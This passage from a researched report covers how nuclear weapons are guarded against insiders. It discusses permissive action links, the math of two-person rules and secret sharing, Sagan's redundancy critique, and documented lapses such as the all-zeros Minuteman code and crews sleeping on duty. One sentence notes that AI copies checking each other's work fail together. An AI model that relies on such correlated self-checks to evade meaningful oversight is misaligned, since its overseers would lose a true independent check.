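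PALs went first to weapons that an ally or an invader might take. Coded switches came later, out of concern about American crews. According to a catalogue summary of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision on the land-based missiles in August 1963 until they had a feasibility report. Elliott writes that Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, got locks installed on Minuteman, but that they were not in real use until 1977. Blair dates the switches on both bombers and land-based missiles to 1976 or 1977.

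The Navy waited until about 1997. It argued that a submarine at sea was hard to capture, had no foreigners aboard and could not count on receiving a code. Some of its other weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had PALs that custodians activated only when the weapons came ashore. The argument about communications had some merit, because a twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits and the slowest transmitters the Navy used to reach submerged submarines sent about one bit a minute. Faster radio was available, but a submarine had to come nearer the surface to receive it.

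About eight years after the submarines got their switches, Elliott still wrote that a crew could in theory conspire to launch without an outside code. He was probably relying on older descriptions.

### Who holds the codes

A PAL shifts trust from the people beside the weapon to the people who hold its code. Wiesner recognized this in 1962, when he told Kennedy that the codes could be held at any level of command and that, if necessary, the American officer guarding a weapon could keep its code himself. That would leave the weapon in "the same state of readiness" as before, but the PAL would not protect it from that officer.

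Giving the codes to more people weakens control but makes it harder for an enemy to disable the whole force. Donald Cotter, a Sandia engineer who later became a senior Pentagon official, described this tradeoff in 1987. He wrote that the US system gave high priority to surviving an attack, which suggests a fairly wide distribution of the codes. *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky, 2005) includes Agnew's recollections of developing the PAL with Cotter.

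The little public information on how codes are handled agrees with him. Cotter credits the Defense Department's communications security experts with devising the scheme. Copies of the PAL codes go to a fair number of headquarters and bases, but not to the commanders of individual weapons. Some air bases appear to hold them in encrypted form, and they are among the first items staff must destroy in an emergency. Far fewer people hold the codes that authenticate an order. According to Elliott, whoever controls the PAL codes must check those authentication codes before accepting a launch order. The unlock codes should go out to the crews only after that check.

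A conspirator who could not unlock a weapon on site might succeed from a headquarters, where a convincing order containing the right code would unlock every weapon that shared it. Blair told Burr about a related Cold War weakness, in which two Minuteman officers could have composed a complete and valid launch order for transmission to the entire strategic missile force. Keeping a code elsewhere would have hindered those two officers, but not officers who already had it. Code stores and message centres therefore need two-person rules at least as strict as those at the weapon.

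Since the 1990s, permissive action links (PALs) have also come to depend on software. Engineers began developing the Code Management System in 1995 to make recoding weapons quicker and simpler. It became fully operational in November 2001, and by spring 2004 it served every US PAL. It consists of nine software products and five pieces of hardware. Shared equipment makes rekeying much easier, but it also makes common-cause failure possible. For example, one cryptographic processor, fitted to weapons in 1997, had a potential Year 2000 fault.

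### Why the armed forces resisted, and what they got in return

Lemnitzer accepted before Holifield's committee that the locks had a use where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he objected to putting them on weapons in purely American hands. He said that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous" and that a hastily engineered device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". At one base, the inspectors had found that the link to NATO's supreme commander in Paris ran over local commercial telephone lines.

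The Joint Chiefs had also argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already "adequately safe" given the forces' mission. Some of the lock's civilian backers also had doubts. Holifield's committee had pressed for the device, but he complained that the administration was going further than the committee had expected. He saw no need for locks on American ships, where they might only cause delay.

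The usual explanation for why the military came to accept the locks is that they gave it more freedom to move weapons. In a crisis, commanders want to get weapons out of their depots, where a few enemy strikes could destroy them all. But a weapon in a forest near the front is much easier for an ally or an advancing army to seize. With the code held at a higher headquarters, commanders could spread out their weapons without giving whoever was nearby the power to use them. Elliott finds it ironic that a control measure made it easier to station more weapons abroad.

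This explanation is plausible, although the 1962 record shows the objections more clearly than any change of mind. Kennedy's halt on shipments must have helped too, since accepting the locks was one of the conditions for ending it. Wiesner had also written that, if necessary, the government could release the combinations to the American custodians in the field and return to the old arrangement. That option made the locks easier to accept, but using it would remove their protection just when fighting seemed likely.

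The conversion was slow, even though the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme at the top of the government's list of priorities that March. In 1974, during the conflict between Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. According to histories, the work took two more years to finish. Yet Stein and Feaver found that in 1981 about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks. Both claims can be true if the officials who declared the work finished in 1976 were counting mechanical combination locks as PALs. Some of those locks were still in service in about 1987, 25 years after Wiesner had recommended them as a stopgap.

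## How much protection a second or third consent adds

Suppose the chance that one person with access attempts a forbidden act in a given year is 1 in 1,000. (The figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one.) If the act needs two people, and each decides independently, the chance that both attempt it in the same year is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. Requiring a third independent person would make it 1 in a billion.

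Warhead designers rely on the same multiplication to meet the Department of Defense's one-in-a-million limit for accidents. Tests and analysis give designers confidence that a single stronglink will fail in fewer than one in a thousand accidents, so they fit two, as the American physicist Sidney Drell explained in 1993. One responds to a coded signal from the operator and the other to the motions of a real flight, so a stray signal that opened one should not open the other. If a single fire could defeat both, multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk.

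For people, the one-in-a-million result is unreliable because it depends on the period chosen. Two officers who turn disloyal in the same year, each unaware of the other, still cannot launch unless they act at the same time. If they had to pick the same day by chance, the yearly risk would fall to about 1 in 365 million. The risk from coincidence is therefore negligible, and nearly all of the risk comes from whatever might prompt both officers to act at once.

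### When one cause moves both people

Suppose that a share b of attempts involves both people together. The yearly risk is then about

b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

The first term covers joint attempts and the second covers coincidences. With p at 1 in 1,000 and b at 5%, joint attempts contribute 50 in a million and coincidences about 0.9. The total risk, 51 in a million, is about fifty times the risk with two independent people, but only about a twentieth of the risk with one person, which is 1,000 in a million.

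The second person therefore divides the risk by roughly 1/b. Better screening can lower p, but it makes the second person more useful only if it also lowers b. If the same causes affect all three people, adding the third lowers the risk only from 51 to 50 in a million. If the third person would join only one in ten of the other two's joint attempts, the risk drops to about 5 in a million. A third officer from another unit, with another commander, adds much more protection than a third member of the same crew.

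*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, reports that conspiracies made up about 10% of the cases in one database of insider crimes. That gives a rough idea of how large b might be. If b were 10%, the risk in the example would be about 101 in a million. The share could be higher under a two-person rule, because the rule gives a thief who could otherwise act alone a reason to recruit someone. But recruiting is dangerous, since the colleague he approaches may report him, and that should deter some people from trying at all. The database can't show which effect is larger. Many nuclear security systems nevertheless assume only one insider, and in a survey of specialists from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

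Collusion is the most obvious shared cause of failure. In 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused for political reasons. Two of them, a personal favourite and a recent addition, then conspired to kill her. The second guard gave her no protection because he shared the first guard's motive.

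Coercion can work even on loyal people. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help, and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Screening the two men separately would not have helped much, because the thieves used the same threat on both.

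The same deception can also fool both people. The bank thieves, for example, arrived at the managers' homes dressed as policemen. When two people are deceived this way, or by a forged launch order, each may take the other's agreement as confirmation, so they are no more independent than two copies of one AI model checking each other's work. Sending the order through separate channels would help, but a stricter loyalty check would not.

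Sagan warned in Stanford News (2017) that insider events that are improbable on any one day become highly probable over time. If 1,000 pairs of people each carry the 51-in-a-million yearly risk for 30 years, the chance of at least one joint attempt is about 78%. It would be 3% if the two people in each pair were independent.

### What the extra consent costs

Each required consent also depends on another person who may be ill, asleep, cut off or dead. If each of two people is unavailable 1% of the time, a rule that needs both will fail 1.99% of the time, almost twice as often as a rule that needs one. Adding a third key holder and letting any two of the three act reduces the failure rate to about 0.03%, because the rule then fails only when at least two are missing. But three pairs could then misuse the system instead of one, so the risk of misuse roughly triples.

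The table shows the exchange for several rules, with p at 1 in 1,000, each person unavailable 1% of the time, and everyone independent.

| Rule | Misuse, chances in a million | Fails when needed | Holders who can seize | Holders who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Two of two | 1 | 1.99% | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3 | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 0.001 | 2.97% | 3 | 1 |
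| Three of five | 0.01 | 0.001% | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns follow from a symmetry between seizing the system and blocking it. Under a k-of-n rule, any k holders can seize the system, and any n − k + 1 can block it, because their refusal leaves only k − 1 willing to act. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of holders, each extra person needed to seize the system reduces by one the number needed to block it. This is the simplest form of the always/never dilemma. The Minuteman rule of two launch votes from five centres leans towards "always", since it still works after three centres are lost.

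A designer has to add holders to make both seizure and obstruction hard. When k of n holders must consent and n is 2k − 1, as in two-of-three and three-of-five, seizing and blocking take the same number of holders.

Common causes also make the availability figures too optimistic. If one absence in twenty affected all three holders together, perhaps because they relied on the same radio link, a two-of-three rule would fail about 0.08% of the time instead of 0.03%. Spreading the holders out makes it less likely that one event will cut them all off. It also makes conferring harder, which may help or hurt depending on whether the order they have received is genuine.

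### Dividing a secret so that a part reveals nothing

Enforcing a threshold with ordinary locks soon becomes impractical. Suppose that eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. Every group of five must face a lock that none of them can open, which requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. In *How to Share a Secret*, the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979) started from this textbook puzzle and replaced the locks with a polynomial.

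For a rule that needs two holders, the polynomial is a straight line. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each holder receives its height at a different nonzero value of x. Any two holders can work out the line, and so the secret, from their two points, but one holder's point fits a line of any slope.

Take the secret 7 and do the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Someone sets up the scheme by choosing a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The three shares are:

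- f(1) = 10;
- f(2) = 13, which becomes 2;
- f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

Any two holders can now work backwards:

- The first and second see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step. The change is −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 is 10 − 3 = 7.
- The second and third see it go from 2 to 5, again a step of 3. Two steps back from 2 is 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7.
- The first and third are two steps apart. The change from 10 to 5 is −5, which equals 6, so each step is 3 and the secret is again 7.

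One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 4 with a slope of 6 would produce that share, and so would a secret of 0 with a slope of 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and all the slopes were equally likely, so her share gives her no reason to prefer any of them. For a threshold of k, Shamir uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. Real systems use a prime far larger than 11 to make guessing the secret impractical.

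Cutting a code in half gives much weaker protection. When two people each held half of the combination to a four-digit mechanical lock, either of them had only 100 possibilities left to try. Trying them all at ten seconds each would take about 17 minutes, compared with 28 hours for the whole code. If the same code had been divided with Shamir's method, a person with one share would still have had all 10,000 possibilities to try. But the lock would have needed a way to do the arithmetic, which was not practical for a mechanical lock of the early 1960s.

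Whoever runs Shamir's scheme can issue new shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new polynomial with the same value at x = 0. If the scheme requires two shares, a thief who stole one before the change and one after it could not combine them to find the secret, because the two points lie on different lines. The scheme can also give some people more weight. In Shamir's example of a company that requires three shares to sign a cheque, each executive holds one share, each vice-president two and the president three. The president can therefore sign alone, so a threshold scheme prevents unilateral control only if no one person holds enough shares to meet the threshold.

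The mathematics protects the secret only while it is split into shares. The person who creates the shares knows the whole secret, unless the designers take further precautions. Shamir's cheque-signing machine stores no secret between uses, but it rebuilds the whole key for each signature and then destroys it. Someone who altered the machine to keep a copy would need no accomplices from then on. The scheme also does not reduce b, since coerced or deceived holders will supply valid shares.

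### Sagan's case against adding people

After the September 2001 attacks, many experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, each of which affects a different part of the formula.

Sagan first argues that an extra component can bring down all the others, which his article illustrates with jet engines. Another engine helps keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it may also explode and destroy them. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If failures are rare, an aircraft with two engines has about 80% of the crash risk of an aircraft with one, and an aircraft with three has about 120%. The third engine adds another possible explosion but little protection, because with two engines it is already very unlikely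 that all of them will simply stop.

Adding guards can increase the risk of theft, because every guard with access to a weapon is another possible thief. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The effect of adding a person depends heavily on whether that person gains access or only a veto. Changing a two-of-two rule to two-of-three creates new pairs who can misuse the system, as Sagan would predict, while changing it to three-of-three creates none. A third required consent may add almost no protection, and it will make the system less available, but it cannot by itself make misuse easier. Misuse could become easier if the third person also had to stand beside the weapon, armed and able to threaten the other two.

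Sagan's second reason is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to make up for it. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led terrorism task force each wrongly thought that the other was monitoring his emails to a foreign extremist.

The formula leaves out this danger because it covers only acts that need both people, such as a launch in which two people must turn keys. In a maintenance bay, a saboteur may only need his partner not to notice. If the partner misses a wrong act 10% of the time, the risk is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10, or 100 in a million, even without collusion. A second watcher who was equally alert and independent of the first would cut the risk to 10 in a million. But if having company made both watchers so careless that each missed more than about 32% of wrong acts, two watchers would be worse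 than one.

The main dispute is still over how strong shirking is. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that reducing each guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value was more plausible. Combined effectiveness then declines slowly after a peak, without collapsing. The two versions give similar results for small numbers of guards. A second guard raises combined effectiveness from 75% to 84% in Sagan's version and 87% in Bunn's. A third lowers it slightly to 83% in Sagan's but raises it to 90% in Bunn's. Both versions therefore favour adding a second person and disagree only from the third onwards.

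Bunn also pointed out that a very small guard force may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule. With more guards, managers can make sure nobody performs a critical task alone. He noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper, supports Sagan's side by showing that free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable, though the result depends on how much effort each person withdraws.

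The third reason is overconfidence. Each booster joint on the space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings, so that the second would seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch in January 1986, managers at the booster manufacturer wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle exploded. Sagan thinks that faith in the backup led the managers to accept a danger they would otherwise have avoided. Other writers put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's habits in judging acceptable risk.

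Overconfidence raises p in the formula, because managers who trust the two-person rule may screen people less carefully or ignore warning signs. With b at 5%, this could waste a good part of the rule's benefit, but p would have to rise about sixteenfold before two people were as risky as the original lone person. If b were 50%, p would only have to double.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three effects in a generic guard force. Shared failure made security worse as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and added to the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan found that overconfidence did not make security worse by itself, although it left the system more exposed to a shared failure. The simulation assumes that the ability to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows, so more infiltrators get in. The results are a reason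 for caution about hiring guards quickly, but they provide little evidence about adding one well-vetted officer whose consent is required.

None of these models uses measured rates of shirking or collusion at nuclear sites. Bunn found no public data on how strong Sagan's effects were, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already stage. These exercises might show how guards perform in groups of different sizes, but guards know when a test is under way and are least likely to shirk then.

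## How well the safeguards have worked against insiders

There is no public record of an unauthorized nuclear launch or detonation in any country. Even the harshest critics of US nuclear safety accept this for American weapons. Blair notes that none detonated at full scale, although at least 1,200 were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, a history of a missile field in South Dakota, confirms that the Air Force never launched a Minuteman "in anger".

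No unauthorized launch or detonation has occurred in the 64 years since Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe in 1962, but that record is too short to show that the yearly risk was very low. If the risk had been 4.6% each year, the chance of 64 years without such an event would be 0.954^64, or about 5%. Statisticians call 4.6% the 95% upper bound because any higher yearly risk would make such a record less than 5% likely. A yearly risk of 1% would produce 64 years without an event slightly more often than not. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without an event.

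Counting weapon-years instead of years gives the same bound on the yearly total. Ten thousand weapons over 64 years make 640,000 weapon-years, so the bound for any one weapon is ten thousand times smaller, but multiplying it by ten thousand weapons cancels the difference.

The record can barely rule out even the invented figures used earlier for pairs who might conspire, and only if every attempt succeeded. A force of 1,000 pairs, each with a 51-in-a-million yearly risk of a joint attempt, would see at least one attempt in about 5% of years, which is just above the bound. An unauthorized explosion would be very hard to hide, but a government could easily keep a foiled attempt secret.

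The record also doesn't show which safeguards stopped people and which ones hardly anyone tried to defeat. Documented breaches and declassified papers are better evidence, although most of them concern the United States.

### The all-zeros code

The best-known dispute over an American nuclear lock concerns the coded switch for the Minuteman missile. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recalls asking McNamara about the locks he had ordered as defence secretary. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential to preventing an unauthorized launch. He asked "Who the hell authorized that?" when Blair told him that Strategic Air Command had then set all the locks to eight zeros and that everyone knew the combination.

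Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early to mid-1970s. He says his crew's checklist required them to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero. In his view, the command worried much less about a rogue crew than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. In a letter published in *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (Blair, 2008), he adds that commanders feared an attack on headquarters would leave nobody able to send the codes.

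Blair called the locks PALs, although they were coded switches on the missile. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who had researched PALs, corrected him in *The secret code is 00000000*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. Bellovin was still "not particularly surprised" by the all-zero code, given how much the Pentagon feared that a lock would fail in wartime.

Press reports revived the story in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee demanded an explanation. The military replied in a letter that eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Nextgov relied on a Foreign Policy journalist's account of the letter. The blog Commonplace Fun Facts (2020) quotes more of the letter, including a statement that the launch centres do not store the launch codes.

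Blair (2015) answered with passages from the Air Force's technical manuals. In the June 1973 version, the eight thumbwheels on the unlocking panel stay at 00000000 "under normal conditions". A crew member unlocks the missiles by turning a switch 45 degrees, and the launch checklist has no step for entering a code first. The March 1978 version adds that step and changes the normal setting to P7P7P7P7P7P7. Blair says the Air Force showed this newer panel in its letter to Congress and claimed that crews had needed an outside code during the 1970s, but did not mention that the equipment had changed in 1977.

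The manuals do not quite disprove the Air Force's denial. "Normal conditions" might describe where the wheels rested between launches, and the manuals cover different models, Minuteman II in 1973 and Minuteman III in 1978. But a crew that followed the 1973 checklist would have turned the switch with the wheels still at zero. The Air Force could perhaps argue that digits on permanent display were not a code. Its denial would then be literally true, but the Air Force would be conceding Blair's main point.

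The strongest evidence is Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, which Blair quotes. It describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centre to eliminate its "independent launch capability". Crews therefore had what they needed to unlock their missiles until that year, whatever the digits were. The press reports were probably wrong to date the practice from 1962, because in August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility study of the Minuteman lock.

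Even with the codes set to zeros, one officer could not launch alone, because the two-person key turn and the voting between centres still applied. But crews who agreed to act together did not need a code from outside.

### How Rivet Save let one officer sleep

According to Blair, the 1977 plan, called Rivet Save, was meant to save money by reducing the number of missile officers. The remaining officers would have to go on duty more often, so Strategic Air Command decided to let one member of a crew sleep during a shift. To compensate for relaxing the two-person rule, it removed the enabling code from the launch centres, then installed new panels that could unlock the missiles only with a code sent in the launch order.

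The Park Service history supports the explanation about staffing. Under the old system, crews worked tours of 36 to 40 hours about five times a month, alternating between the launch centre and the building above it. In July 1977 the Air Force replaced these tours with single 24-hour shifts underground, about eight times a month. Craig Manson, a former missile officer, remembered spending 24 hours of each old tour underground. By those figures, each officer went from about 120 hours underground a month to 192, so fewer officers could cover the same posts. Manson still welcomed the change because he had found the old tours "horrible".

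After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair pressed it to consider how terrorists might seize a launch centre, and in 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on the danger. Bellovin believed that the article had prompted the new lock. It may have helped, but the command's history links the new panels directly to the sleeping officer.

Rivet Save probably made it harder for a disloyal crew to launch, since neither officer now had the unlock code. It gave less protection against other misconduct. A sleeping officer cannot notice a partner tampering with equipment, and the coded switch does not make up for that.

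### Sleeping crews and open doors

Blair writes that crews had been sleeping on duty "all along", in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. The violations continued after one officer was allowed to sleep. Blair says it is "not rare" for the officer on watch to fall asleep too, and he describes crews pulling the circuit breakers on their alarms so they could rest. This is one former officer's testimony, and he gives no figures. The lapses matter because a single crew's launch vote can take effect after half an hour unless another crew objects, which a crew cannot do while asleep with its alarms off.

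The Air Force has confirmed some lapses. In July 2008, three missile officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area with launch code devices in their possession. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force removed all three from missile duty, docked their pay, and disciplined six other officers, including two squadron commanders. The magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports two more cases from 2013, one at Minot and one at Malmstrom in Montana. In each, a crew broke the rules by deliberately leaving the blast door open while one officer slept.

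Separate crews could also help each other break the rules. In a story from the Park Service history, an officer wanted to listen to a football game over the radio system that headquarters used for unannounced checks. An officer in another launch centre agreed to impersonate him if headquarters called, then telephone him with any message. Their purpose was harmless, but requiring launch votes from separate centres protects against a rogue crew only if officers in one centre will not cover for officers in another.

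Officers have also sometimes concealed breaches. According to Blair, a launch officer in Wyoming accidentally fired his pistol on duty in the late 1980s, and members of his squadron, including its commander, tried to cover it up. When colleagues hide what they see, the two-person rule cannot "practically eliminate" the opportunity for sabotage or an unauthorized launch attempt, as Air Force Magazine (1988) claimed it did.

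### Ellsberg in the Pacific

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied nuclear command in the Pacific before the United States had PALs. In 1959 and 1960 he visited every American command post there with a Navy research team. *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (Ellsberg, 2009) describes single-pilot fighter-bombers at Kadena, on Okinawa, loaded with 1.1-megaton bombs and ready to take off within ten minutes.

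Ellsberg learned that Admiral Harry Felt, the regional commander, had authorized his subordinates to use nuclear weapons when they could not reach higher command. Washington lost contact with Hawaii about once a day on average, and Hawaii lost contact with the western Pacific just as often. A major at Kunsan in South Korea, who had twelve such aircraft, "felt he could order these planes into action", Ellsberg told reporters, according to The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977). Ellsberg also concluded that officers could easily sidestep the two-person rule for firing nuclear weapons, according to The Statesman's *Ellsberg's nuclear odyssey*, a review of his later book.

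Much of this comes from Ellsberg alone, often decades after the event. Other historical work supports his account of predelegation, but the major's remark is evidence only of what the major believed he could do. If Ellsberg was right about the daily outages, the officers had many chances to act without orders, and none is known to have taken one. Discipline seems to have restrained them more than physical barriers did, because the pilots flew alone and the bombs had no PALs.

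### What 1,500 safety reports can show

The Air Force recorded nearly 1,500 nuclear safety incidents between 2009 and 2013, or almost six a week, according to a list released under the Freedom of Information Act. Blair writes that they included faulty weapons and handling equipment, security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional.

The total sounds worse than it is because the reports are "Dull Swords", a category for minor incidents. The Black Vault's *Dull Sword Incidents* explains that the category can include problems with a vehicle that can carry nuclear weapons but has none aboard. Blair does not say how many of the incidents broke the two-person rule. Without that number and the number of tasks done under the rule, nobody can calculate how often it fails. A rising total might also mean that units were reporting more honestly.

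The lists can also miss serious events. Air Combat Command gave a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists its records since 1992 of Dull Swords and of a more serious category, "Bent Spears". The records contained no Bent Spears, although a military news article had used that label for the 2007 flight of six nuclear weapons from Minot. The Federation's *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* suggests that the Air Force never formally categorized the flight, which may be why the general who led a review could call it "an isolated incident".

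The list shows that people break nuclear safety rules on purpose and that their colleagues or inspectors catch some of them, but not how many they miss.

### A sergeant, a spy and six missiles

In 1958 an American sergeant with a pistol locked himself in a building at RAF Sculthorpe, a US air base in Norfolk, England, and threatened to kill himself. He surrendered after about eight hours. Days later, the air minister assured Parliament that no individual could set off a nuclear explosion (Hansard, *Incident Sculthorpe*).

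Four years later the prime minister admitted that the building had contained "some explosive" and that the sergeant might conceivably have set it off. He still denied that the building had contained any fissionable material, which a nuclear explosion requires. In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard (1962), one member of Parliament said US authorities had now admitted that the sergeant had threatened to destroy a nuclear device. Another said American statements contradicted the government's account "in almost every particular".

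If the members were right, both the screening of personnel and the rule against leaving anyone alone with a weapon failed. The remaining protection would have been the weapon's design, since PALs did not yet exist. If the prime minister was right, the building held no complete weapon, and keeping the fissionable material elsewhere had removed the nuclear danger.

The reliability programme did not stop Christopher Cooke, deputy commander of a Titan II missile crew, from giving the Soviet Union information about launch codes and attack options around 1980. Blair, citing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, reports an assessment that this was perhaps the worst security breach in the Air Force's history. He adds that the damage went far beyond Titan because the whole nuclear force used the same codes. Cooke's disclosures included a "flag word" that appeared in every order to carry out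 the nuclear war plan. A Soviet listener who knew it could have recognized an American launch order before American crews had finished authenticating it.

The two-person rule could do little here, because Cooke did the damage by talking to a foreign government, far from any weapon. The compromised flag word stayed in use until the Air Force understood what he had done and changed it, which protected later messages. Blair's account does not suggest that Cooke gave the Soviet Union the means to launch American missiles.

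The 2007 flight tested whether people would notice an accidental error. Crews at Minot loaded a bomber with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that they believed were unarmed, and it flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability* quotes a newspaper report that the error went unnoticed for 36 hours. It also mentions an incident in late 2006 that the Department of Defense did not discover until March 2008.

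A second person would have helped little at Minot if both people believed the missiles were unarmed. The Air Force's storage rules made such a mistake easier. They let a unit store nuclear and inert weapons together as long as it "delineates" them, according to the investigation report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA*. The investigators suggested storing them separately. The mistake did not test the missiles' locks, since nobody was trying to arm the warheads.

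### Drugs, cheating and the reliability programme

A drug investigation in 2014 found 11 missile officers guilty of using cocaine and ecstasy, according to *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, a summary by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The investigators then discovered that 34 officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams. The Air Force eventually decertified 92 officers.

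Both cases tested the Personnel Reliability Program, whose compulsory drug tests should have made the drug use hard to hide. The cheating also weakened the two-person rule, because commanders rely partly on exams to know that an officer understands the task well enough to notice a partner's wrong act. Investigators discovered the cheating during an inquiry into something else. Colleagues who knew about it had either kept quiet or failed to get anyone to act.

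The number of removals is hard to interpret as a measure of the programme's success. The three officers decertified after falling asleep in 2008 and the 92 decertified in 2014 had all passed its screening. A high number could mean that supervisors were strict or that the programme had let in many unsuitable people, while a low number could mean good recruits or lax supervision. To find out how many unreliable people remain, the Air Force would need to examine a random sample of those still certified, using investigators outside their chain of command.

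Morale may affect reliability too. The Associated Press (2014) reported that a draft RAND Corporation study had found "burnout" among members of the missile force, whose work was exhausting and unrewarding. In 2011 and 2012, their court-martial rate was more than twice the rate for the Air Force as a whole. These findings do not show that anyone was close to misusing a weapon. But Bunn and Sagan, drawing on insider cases from many fields, warn managers not to ignore disgruntlement, because employees who feel badly treated are more likely to turn against the organization.

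### Locks, people and convenience

No insider is publicly known to have defeated a working PAL or coded switch. The known weaknesses came from Strategic Air Command, which controlled the locks and preferred readiness to the added protection they could have given. It left the Minuteman code in the launch centres. On alert bombers, Blair writes, crews set the bombs' PALs to zero after loading them and relied on the coded switch in the cockpit, so the PALs protected bombs in storage but not those on aircraft ready to leave.

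The human failures had such different causes that no single check would have caught them all. Better screening might have kept the sergeant or Cooke away from nuclear work, but it would not have prevented the mistake at Minot. Bunn and Sagan therefore advise managers not to rely on background checks alone or look only for malicious insiders.

Local convenience explains most of the rest. Crews slept, silenced alarms and left doors open because the rules were tiresome and nothing bad happened when they broke them. Bunn and Sagan tell managers not to assume that staff follow security rules, especially when the rules slow down ordinary work. A malicious insider can exploit these habits without recruiting anyone. At a centre where such lapses are common, someone who wanted to tamper with equipment could wait until the second officer was asleep and the alarms were off.

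The guide also urges managers to plan for prevention to fail. With nuclear weapons, that means retaking a site while its locks still hold. In 2013, security forces at Malmstrom failed to respond adequately to a simulated hostile takeover of a missile silo during an inspection, according to Fox News' *Key findings in AP nuclear missile corps probe*. The unit passed only when inspectors returned that October.

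## What happened to nuclear weapons during coups and allied conflicts

During a coup, two sets of leaders may each claim to be the government, and the officers who look after nuclear weapons have to decide whose orders to follow. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) examines nine states that have built nuclear weapons, excluding Israel. In four of them (France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union), a severe political crisis affected the security or control of the weapons. Coups in allied countries, and conflicts between those countries, have also involved American weapons stored there.

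The danger in each crisis depended on who held the weapons, who held any codes, what the plotters could have done, and what restrained them.

### France, April 1961

During the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. Their leader was Maurice Challe, who had commanded all French forces there until the previous year. By morning they had the support of about 25,000 troops. Soldiers and scientists were at the time preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Sahara.

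Most writers say the French exploded the device to keep it from the generals, but this is disputed. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces the story to a two-page article from 1968 by the American strategist Donald Brennan, who relied largely on one anonymous participant, "Dr. X". Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist, talked to former French officials and decided in 2008 that the story was untrue. He returned to the question in *When Armies Divide*, the subject of RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013). Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear analyst, reconstructed the events from memoirs, interviews and official papers, and thinks neither version is accurate.

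General Jean Thiry, who ran the test, had the device. He reported to the defence ministry in Paris and to France's atomic energy commission. But the base depended on Algiers for supplies and came under the Sahara military command for its defence. On 23 April people at the base learned that the head of that command, General Gustave Mentré, had sided with the rebels. His headquarters told all units in the region to obey Challe. The published accounts mention no code that Paris could have withheld, only a key, kept by the military, for starting the final assembly.

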